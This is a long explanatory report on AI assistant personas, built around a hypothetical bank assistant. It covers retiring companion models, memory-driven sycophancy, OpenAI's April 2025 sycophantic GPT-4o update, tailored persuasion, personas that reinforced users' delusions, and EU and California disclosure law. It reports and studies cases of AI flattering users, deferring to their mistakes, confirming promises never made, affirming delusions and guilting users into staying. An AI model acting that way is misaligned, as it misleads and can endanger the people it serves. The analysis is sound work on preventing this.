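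Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" message kept people in the app, while other messages made people angry enough to reply. Many replied out of politeness. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, even when the message seemed designed to cause it. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only time in the app would count this as success, but a final experiment found that such tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app.

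A bank has its own reasons to keep people talking. When a customer says goodbye, Maya could reply, "Before you go, there's something you should know about your savings," and then offer a loan. Maya should state the information at once if it is urgent, and otherwise say goodbye.

### What a provider owes

A provider doesn't have to keep a persona forever. Replika's owner was responding to a regulator when it changed the chatbot, and OpenAI presented a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. Old models also cost money to run. The more practical question is how a company should end or change a persona that people have come to depend on.

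*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the August switch, recommends gradual rollouts, clear schedules and a short period in which the old and new models are both available. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the 2026 retirement, yet Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around that date. The notice gave people time to organize a protest, but also to save their conversations and find something else, so the peak doesn't show that the notice failed.

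Advance notice also lets people say goodbye. One GPT-4o user wrote that they wished for that chance, and 44% of Kirk and colleagues' participants took it when the month ended, even though it took extra time. Saying goodbye to the coldest version left 16% of people feeling worse, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions. A company that plans to make a companion colder might therefore do better to offer the goodbye before the change.

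The Replika experiment suggests that letting users restore the old persona reduces mourning. But a company can't offer this if it withdrew the persona for being dangerous. In that case, it should explain the reason plainly so that users don't mistake a safety measure for personal rejection. It should also direct people in distress to human help.

Lai's other suggestions include archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Lai also argues that a company that deliberately cultivates a companion-like persona can't treat replacing that persona as a purely technical matter. This seems right, because the company helped create the attachment. Replika advertised "the AI companion who cares", so it owed its users more than a company owes customers who have grown fond of a plain tool. OpenAI's position is less clear. It sold GPT-4o as a general assistant, but during the GPT-5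 launch it asked the model to write its own eulogy, which encouraged people to think of the model as someone who was dying.

These duties don't depend on companion chatbot laws, which may add requirements of their own.

### How the designs compare

With a shared persona, everyone feels a change at once. This makes the damage widespread, but it also makes the loss easier to see and protest. The #keep4o campaign succeeded in August 2025 partly because thousands of people could name what they had lost.

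Letting users shape their own personas doesn't protect them from simultaneous changes if they all use the same underlying system. Each Replika user had a different companion, and one update altered them all. Many #keep4o campaigners had also personalized ChatGPT. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of their companion. Such a loss is more personal because nobody else knew Rui and the user had helped create him. In a supplementary study, De Freitas and colleagues found that the sense of a lost identity led to more mourning among users who had invested more in their companions.

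A persona that a user has shaped may be easier to move to another service, if the provider lets users export its description and memories. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Others believed that their companions existed only in that app and grieved as if for a death. Loi argues that people may be attached to a recognizable character even when it is unclear whether the system behind it is still the same. An export would help people with this kind of attachment, but probably not the user who thought Rui needed GPT-4o.

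Users have less to lose when an assistant's identity lasts only one session, because it has no shared history and often no name, but they may still become attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month in every condition. In Wu's count, only 11% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned personalized support or a shared history, far fewer than mentioned style or the quality of answers, which suggests that people could miss an unnamed assistant for its manner alone.

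Keeping values fixed, as in the compromise view, might preserve much of what matters. De Freitas and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on moral traits than on memories to judge whether someone is still the same person. But their own participants mourned a companion that had turned cold, even though it otherwise thought and acted as before. Warmth may be too important in a companion to be adjustable.

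### Attachment to a bank or airline assistant

Most of the evidence about grief comes from people who wanted a companion, so a bank's customers would probably grieve less if it retired Maya. A voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa is a closer comparison, and Replika users expected to mourn one less than their companions. The subject of the conversation also matters. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the model by 9 points compared with conversations about policy, and most banking questions are no more intimate than policy. An airline passenger stranded overnight may have an emotional conversation with the airline's assistant, but probably won't have another for a year.

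A few customers may still become attached. A third of the participants in that trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general assistants such as ChatGPT. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also found that people's experience with their own AI companions strongly affected how they saw a generic chatbot. Someone who already has an AI companion might therefore treat Maya more like a friend than the bank intended. The bank should be most careful with customers who write often about debt or bereavement, since they may become attached, and a user's distress can make a persona drift.

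The practical losses apply to the bank's customers more than the grief does. A customer with aphasia may have spent weeks finding settings that make Maya's replies readable, and another may be halfway through a disputed payment. When the bank replaces Maya, it should transfer those settings and case files, explain what the new assistant does differently, and keep the old one available for a while if it is safe to do so. Customers need the same explanation if the bank keeps Maya but changes the model behind it.

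## Whether assistants that adapt to users become too agreeable or persuasive

Suppose a customer tells Maya, her bank's assistant, in January that only fools pay off a mortgage early. In June, the customer asks whether to put a £10,000 bonus toward her mortgage or into the bank's investment fund. If Maya has a memory, the model may receive the customer's opinion along with her question, and it could please her by repeating that opinion. Critics of adaptive assistants worry about this kind of sycophancy. They also worry about persuasion, in which the bank would use what it knows about the customer to sell her the fund. So far, the evidence for sycophancy is much stronger.

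### The means and the incentive to agree

A model can tailor its agreement to a user only if it has information about the user's views or can infer them. A stored profile provides that information, and training can make the model more likely to use it to agree with the user. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If users' approval counts toward the score, and people sometimes approve of hearing that they are right, the model may learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

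Approval may be a weaker incentive to agree than this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. In one from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, with the rest tied. In a collection from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was also often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing does no harm.

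Developers also use models to grade replies, which can create a similar incentive by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on 20 such sets of criteria, versions of a small model agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, so we can't infer from the result how common the problem is. But a bank that graded Maya's replies for supportiveness could have the same problem.

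### Memory profiles and raw conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested what happens when a model has a real user's history. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, such as a conflict over travel or eating habits, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

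Each model answered with no history, with a student's raw conversations, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model wrote based on those conversations. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers with no history and the change in percentage points with each kind of history.

| Model | No history | Raw conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
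| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the profile, unlike the conversations, came with an instruction to personalize the answer. A bank that tells Maya to "use what you know about the customer" may get more agreement than it intends.

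Tailoring doesn't explain all of this. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. Three models became more agreeable even after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student, so the effect in those models seems to be general.

A second test did find that models tailored their answers to users' views. Students rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. The match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently from the simple profiles they used.

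Newer models show the same tendency, though some only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models. When that user's profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference, so the match between profile and message mattered here. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

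### How a memory loses the correction

Memory can also make a model less accurate because of what it leaves out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. They counted how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history:

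sycophancy = questions switched to the user's mistaken answer / questions first answered correctly

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it received the whole earlier conversation. With three commercial memory products, the rate ranged from 18.1% to 41.2%. The increase was much smaller on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that turns a conversation into short notes. Suppose a customer says her overdraft is free until June, and Maya explains that it isn't. The software may store "customer's overdraft is free until June" and discard the explanation. Next month the model receives the mistake as a fact about the customer. In simulations with one product, Mem0, the rate of sycophancy was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported or challenged the user's mistake. When the user had admitted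 the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

The researchers reduced the problem by storing the assistant's replies too, or by summarizing the whole conversation. A bank buying a memory product could sensibly require either.

A customer may also misremember what Maya said. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes a category for models that confirm memories they don't have. If a customer writes, "You promised in March to waive this fee," an agreeable Maya might apologize for forgetting. The bank would then have a record of its assistant confirming a promise that nobody made.

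Personal information doesn't always make a model defer to the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of users. With a description, the models generally validated users' feelings more. They also challenged the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position in debates. The descriptions covered traits such as age and personality rather than opinions, so they gave the models less to agree with than a bank's memory of a customer might. Still, Maya might challenge a customer's view when advising on a budget but defer to the same customer in a dispute over a fee.

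### The April 2025 update

The best-known case of a sycophantic assistant affected everyone who used the model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's longer account, published on May 2, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward it.

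The update also changed how the model used memory. In May 2025, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The statement was about OpenAI's own product, and Jain and colleagues' results appeared later that year.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

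A bank could easily make the same mistake. If customers rate a more agreeable Maya higher, the bank can't tell from the ratings whether Maya has become more helpful or has only stopped correcting people.

### Tailored persuasion

Persuasion differs from sycophancy in that the model's replies are meant to change the user's view rather than shift toward it. Personal information about the user could help the model choose arguments, but two large studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much it helps.

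In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

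When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. The article also reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information, but only because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the odds were 49% higher with the information, and the plausible range was from 3% lower to 128% higher. The study therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

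In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models that were trying to persuade them. The researchers personalized the models' replies in three ways. They told the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included personal data, or used such data to predict which reply would persuade that person most. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point.

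After the correction, the two results are compatible. A shift of 0.43 points out of 100 equals less than 0.02 points on Salvi and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, which is far too small for their study to detect. Their most striking result compared a personalized model with people, so it combined the effect of personalization with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person.

If there is a real difference, the studies' designs could also explain it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to use the personal data "astutely" and limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. That limit may make it more important to choose the right argument for a particular person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were about participants' own opinions. A model without personal data could learn those opinions from the conversation, in which case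 the data would add less.

In that study, other changes mattered more than personalization. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. But the more persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. So a shared Maya that gave every customer many doubtful facts about the bank's fund could sell more of it than a Gus that knew each customer well.

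These were political opinions, though, and buying a financial product may be different. Akbulut and colleagues describe research by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, including in how much they would pay or donate. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that knowing someone's personality or moral outlook may help more in persuading them than knowing their age or gender. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics, but said they expected future experiments to find one.

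Tailoring can also backfire if the profile is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals tailored to the recipient raised more in donations than generic appeals in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to someone else did worse than generic ones in both.

Persuading someone in one conversation is also different from gaining influence over them across months. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, neither kind of personalization made people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI. On the first day, people with a personalized model were less inclined to follow its advice than people with an ordinary one, perhaps because they found it presumptuous, but the gap narrowed over the week. People whose model had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The bank also can't learn from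 a five-day trial what a customer would accept after a year.

### Personas that reinforce delusions

An assistant's agreement becomes dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. Jain and colleagues cite two cases reported by The New York Times. In one, a ChatGPT user became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. In the other, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a building and fly if he believed hard enough.

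In some cases, the user also develops a persona that shares the belief. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and described a pattern in which users said they had "awakened" a character in ChatGPT, usually with GPT-4o. The character claimed to be conscious and wrote mystical texts about spirals, which the users posted online. Some users shared prompts for producing similar characters, or saved descriptions of their own character so they could recreate it on another company's model.

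Lopez found that psychosis was "the exception, not the rule" and considered many cases harmless, but thought most of these personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs. Some personas rejected the spiral ideas, apparently because their users did. That would fit sycophancy, with each persona reflecting the user who shaped it.

Memory's role is unclear. Lopez reports that users thought ChatGPT's ability to recall past chats contributed, but OpenAI released that feature on April 10, 2025, and the cases had begun to multiply at the start of the month. Lopez thinks a March 27 update to GPT-4o is a more likely cause than memory. The later sycophantic update came too late to have started the increase.

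This is one observer's account of public posts, and we can't determine from it how common such personas are or whether they caused anyone's beliefs. Lopez also describes the personas as parasites that promote their own interests. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offered a simpler explanation for the users' behavior, that they believed the characters were conscious and wanted to help them.

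Kelley and Riedl cite several case studies in which a chatbot's excessive validation may have reinforced harmful beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper by Moore and colleagues that analyzes chat logs from "delusional spirals". Case studies and logs can show how a conversation developed, but they can't easily show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

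A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in California in July 2026 alleges that ChatGPT used its memory of the plaintiff's bipolar diagnosis and beliefs to create intimacy and keep him talking, according to Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*. The plaintiff alleges that he told GPT-4o he had bipolar disorder and feared he was having a delusion. He alleges that the model treated his doubts as part of a spiritual test, affirmed that he was Jesus and later spoke to him as God, and that this contributed to a suicide attempt, which he survived.

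No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaint, but hadn't answered the specific claims when Brinsa wrote in September. The worst alleged exchanges took place in March 2025, before the sycophantic update. Even if the account is accurate, a court would have to separate the effect of stored memories from the effect of earlier messages in the same chat, which a model can use without a memory feature.

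### A stored wish for criticism

Defenders of personas that adapt to users reply that memory can make an assistant less sycophantic. A customer could tell Gus, "Correct me when I'm wrong, even if I sound sure," and the bank could give Gus that request again in every later session.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The users showed their openness in the message itself, so a stored request for disagreement might work less well. Bensal and colleagues found that accurate memories could also correct a model's mistakes. When the stored belief was right and the model's original answer was wrong, the model switched to the right answer 72–87% of the time on moral questions and 38–43% on science questions.

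But this protects only customers who ask for it, and the people who most need correcting may be the least likely to ask. Inferring the preference could make matters worse, since Kelley and Riedl found that models became more open to users' positions when they predicted that the user wanted validation. The bank could instead make correction the default for everyone, as the compromise view recommends, and let customers choose only how gently Maya corrects them.

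The defenders also point out that a shared persona can be sycophantic to everyone, as the April 2025 update was. The choice of model can matter as much as memory. In Jain and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 Mini gave sycophantic answers 73% of the time with no history, slightly more than the roughly 69% for Claude Sonnet 4 with a memory profile. A bank that stored nothing about its customers but chose an agreeable model would do little to reduce sycophancy. Training a model to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic to every user.

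A fault shared across users is easier to notice, though. OpenAI saw the problem within days partly because many people were using the same updated model. If Gus repeats one customer's opinion about mortgages back to them, nobody else will see the answer, and the customer will probably be pleased with it.

To find such cases, the bank could run a sample of questions twice, with and without the customer's profile, and have staff check any answers that differ in substance. Some differences would be appropriate, since a customer's income should affect loan advice. For the customer with the £10,000 bonus, the model needs her mortgage rate, her other debts and any early repayment charge. The bank could leave her remark about fools out of the prompt.

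## What the law requires a named persona to disclose

The law mostly leaves a bank free to name its assistant Maya, give it a warm manner and have it remember customers, but each of these choices can change what the bank must disclose. The basic duty, called bot disclosure, is to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The European Union has required this since August 2026, and California will require it of many large companies' customer-service chatbots from January 2027. Several American states also regulate companion chatbots, a legal category for chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship over repeated interactions. Maya could fall into that category if it remembers people and chats about their lives.

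If the bank has customers in Ireland, California and New York, it must either present Maya in one way that satisfies all three sets of rules or give customers different versions.

### Who has to inform people in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, explain how to apply the rule, which took effect on August 2. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but regulators will probably start from them.

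A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A bank that commissions Maya and runs it under its own brand is probably the provider, even if another company made the language model. If the bank uses a vendor's chatbot unchanged and under the vendor's name, the vendor has to build in the notice. A company outside the EU also has to comply if people use the system's output in the EU, so a British bank with Irish customers is covered.

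Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits.

The Commission says the rule should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much and adjust their trust. A notice can do only part of this, because a customer learns from it that Maya is an AI, but not that Maya is better at answering questions about balances than about investments.

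### Why "assistant" is not enough

The notice has to say explicitly that the customer is dealing with something artificial. According to the European Commission, a generic reference to an "assistant" is too ambiguous on its own, presumably because people work as assistants too. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough either, nor is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". Even "this system uses LLMs" is inadequate, because many customers won't know that an LLM is a large language model or realize that nobody is typing the replies.

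The bank owes customers the same notice whether or not its assistant has a persona. Replacing the name Maya with a label such as "Billing assistant" wouldn't give that notice, because customers still couldn't tell whether a human or a program is answering. Adding "AI" to the label would make that clear.

The bank can choose the form of the notice, such as a greeting, a banner near the text box, a permanent badge or, on the phone, a spoken sentence. The notice also has to work for the people likely to use the service. A badge that a screen reader skips wouldn't inform a blind customer, and a distinctive tone at the start of a phone call isn't enough without words.

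Customers can also get confused when employees and the assistant share a chat. The Commission expects the notice to cover any AI-written reply unless an employee who is the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent it. If an employee takes over a dispute but keeps writing as Maya, the customer can't tell which replies came from a person. The bank could avoid this by using the name Maya only for the AI and having employees use their own names.

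### One notice or several

The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before a person's first interaction with the system will probably be enough in most cases. But elsewhere its guidelines call for a notice at least once at the start of an interactive session. The difference matters for a persistent Maya, whose customers may come back for years. If one notice is enough, a customer who saw it in January 2027 might never see it again.

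The bank would be safer showing the notice in every session, which adds only a few words. This would also protect people who share a device, because the duty applies to each person's first interaction. A husband who opens the chat on his wife's tablet may not have seen the notice she saw.

Under the guidelines, reminders are also likely to be necessary in riskier situations. These include conversations with children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and long exchanges in which users may be distressed. They also include financial advice, insurance and complaints, because the risk of misleading people is greater, and AI companions, because users may become attached to or dependent on them.

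A customer who asks Maya, a bank's assistant, for her balance probably needs only the notice at the start. If she then complains about a fee or asks where to invest her savings, the bank should remind her that Maya is an AI. For voice assistants, the Commission also recommends reminders when the system's role changes. That reminder could warn the customer that Maya is less reliable on the new subject.

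Too many reminders can backfire, though. The Commission mentions "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time. A sentence in Maya's reply about investments will probably work better than the same banner after every message.

Attachment is harder for the bank to judge. A warm manner seems to matter more than memory, so the bank should base decisions about reminders on what a customer discusses and how Maya replies, as well as how long the customer has used Maya.

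The assistant must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Customers may not ask directly. A question about when Maya's shift ends suggests that the customer has misunderstood, while wishing Maya a nice Christmas with the family may just be a joke. In both cases, Maya can say in one sentence that it is an AI and then carry on.

The guidelines contain no exception for a persona the user has shaped. If a customer renames Maya "Gus," tells it never to break character, and later asks whether Gus is a person, Gus should still say no. The bank should test this late in long chats and after a session resumes, since assistants can lose their instructions in both cases.

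### Portraits, personalization and the "obvious" exception

A provider doesn't have to give the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt is left. It points out that people who know chatbots exist don't necessarily recognize one when they meet it. A provider can't rely on the exception if its system is open to the public and the users include vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that the system is an AI.

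That rules out the exception for nearly every bank's public assistant, and the Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that need a notice. A bank might still use the exception for an internal tool that only trained employees can open.

Human-like cues weaken the claim further. The Commission's list of relevant features includes a profile picture of a human, a human-sounding voice, the way the system writes and its capacity for "advanced personalised interaction". A shared Maya with a photograph and a natural voice is therefore less obviously an AI. A Maya with no picture is also less obviously an AI if it remembers a customer's house move and asks how it went, because people expect that of an acquaintance.

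A bank should keep the notice whether customers choose the persona's traits or the assistant adapts to them by itself. A customer who chose Gus's name, voice and level of sarcasm from a settings page can hardly think Gus is an employee, but the legal test is about an average member of the likely audience. The argument for dropping the notice is much weaker when the assistant adapts by itself, since customers may not know about the adaptation.

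Companion apps may also have to tell people earlier that they use AI. EU consumer law requires sellers to describe the main characteristics of a service before the customer commits to it. The Commission says the use of AI may be one of those characteristics for a companion or subscription chatbot, even where it is obvious.

### California's rules for customer service

California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026, is about assistants like Maya. The text in *AB 1609* (2026), from the legislation tracker GovBuddy, sets no start date. California laws of this kind normally take effect on the following January 1, and PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) also gives that date, so the bank has until January 1, 2027, to prepare.

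The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and it protects customers whose account address is in California. It exempts consumer reporting agencies, some regulated utility services and hospitals' communications about health care. Banks are not exempt. The California Bankers Association opposed the bill, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026).

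A covered business may not represent that its chatbot is a human, even if it also posts a notice. If the bank's website says that Maya is 34 and comes from Leeds, the claim may violate this ban even with a small "AI" badge beside it.

The business must also disclose that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The June version of the bill applied if a reasonable person "would be" misled, so the final wording probably covers more cases. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous and in the medium the chatbot uses, so if Maya answers the phone, it must make the disclosure aloud.

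The EU requires the bank to give a notice unless it is obvious that the assistant is an AI, while California requires one only if people are likely to be misled. A clumsy chatbot called "Billing assistant" that offers four buttons might need no notice in California, but it would still need one in the EU if it uses AI. Both tests probably lead to the same result for Maya, which is fluent and has a human first name.

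AB 1609 also requires the bank to let customers ask for a human instead of the persona during business hours, through a simple command, menu choice or spoken request. The bank must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of an earlier version argued that time limits would rush employees and cause mistakes.

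EU law gives people no general right to deal with a human instead of a chatbot, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. But companies can't make a chatbot their only contact channel, and the rules for consumer credit and for financial services sold at a distance include a right to human intervention.

In California, the penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether a misleading greeting shown to 1,000 customers counts as one violation or 1,000. Only public prosecutors, not customers, can bring a case under this law.

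### What the older bot law left out

California's 2018 bot law is hard to use against a service assistant. It forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot isn't liable.

Suppose Maya's greeting leads a customer to think Maya is an employee, and the customer asks about an overdraft fee. The older law wouldn't apply, because the bank isn't selling anything in that conversation. If Maya were selling a loan, someone would still have to prove that the bank meant to deceive.

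AB 1609 applies regardless of the bank's motives. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), from the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that generative AI can deceive customers whether or not the business intends it to. This matters especially for personas. A designer may choose the name Maya only because it is friendly, and a model pushed away from its default character may invent a human past that nobody wrote.

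The older law still covers smaller firms because it has no revenue threshold. A local credit union with $50 million in revenue isn't covered by AB 1609, but it still can't deliberately disguise a bot to sell car loans online.

### Why a company might prefer to stay vague

A company has a commercial reason to avoid a clear notice, because a customer who learns that Maya is an AI might ask for an employee, who costs the bank more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an Ipsos paper in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites a survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately.

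These are answers to general survey questions, so the bank can't tell from them how many customers would turn down a loan after reading a notice. People who say they prefer a human may still use Maya to check a balance at midnight.

But any lost sales would be a weak argument against disclosure. If a customer would buy from Maya only because they believe Maya is a person, the sale depends on a mistake that these laws aim to prevent. The bank can still test which clear notice customers like best, such as a dry one or a friendly one.

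### Companion chatbots in twelve states

Persistence has its most direct legal effect under companion chatbot rules. California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet people's social needs, for instance by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship from one conversation to the next.

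A persona with a name and a memory comes closer to this description than an assistant that starts afresh each time, but it doesn't need both. A customer could feel that a relationship was continuing because Maya always had the same name and manner, even if Maya remembered nothing.

The operator of a companion chatbot must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It also needs a published procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. From July 2027, it must report to the state each year on its crisis referrals.

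Unlike AB 1609, SB 243 lets injured users sue. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $10 million. A bank therefore has good reason to care whether Maya counts as a companion.

Twelve states had companion bot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear disclosure and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

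Most of these laws apply to human-like chatbots that sustain relationships across interactions. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", so forgetting users between sessions wouldn't take an assistant outside their definitions.

Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. In Hawaii, a bank would have to determine whether Maya itself meets the definition of a companion. Washington has the strictest identity rule, requiring companies to prevent their companion chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, adult or child.

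More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

### When a service persona could become a companion

California's companion chatbot law excludes a bot "used only for customer service". The bank needs this exclusion for Maya because the law's definition of a companion chatbot is easy to meet. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so Maya could fit it even if the bank didn't design her to meet anyone's emotional needs. Most assistants built on a large language model can be sociable if a user asks them to be.

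Lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion goes. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, describes the exempt service bots as "single-interaction chatbots", although the statute contains no such limit. Under that description, Maya would lose its exemption once it continued an earlier conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises only the possibility that repeated customer interactions could count as "sustained".

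Maya probably doesn't lose the exclusion just by having memory, but it could by doing more than customer service. An assistant that remembers a disputed payment for three weeks keeps information across interactions, but it is still doing only customer service. If a lonely customer writes every night about his divorce, and Maya answers as a friend and asks how he slept, the bank will struggle to argue that he uses it only for customer service.

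The case is harder if Maya asks about a customer's new baby before discussing the customer's savings account. A human clerk might do the same as part of good service. But if Maya keeps bringing up the baby in later chats, the small talk starts to look like a relationship separate from the banking service.

The word "used" also leaves some doubt about whose use counts. The bank may offer Gus only for banking, while one customer uses it mainly as a confidant. Letting customers write their own persona makes this more likely, because they could describe Gus as a best friend or a boyfriend, so a menu limited to tone and length is safer.

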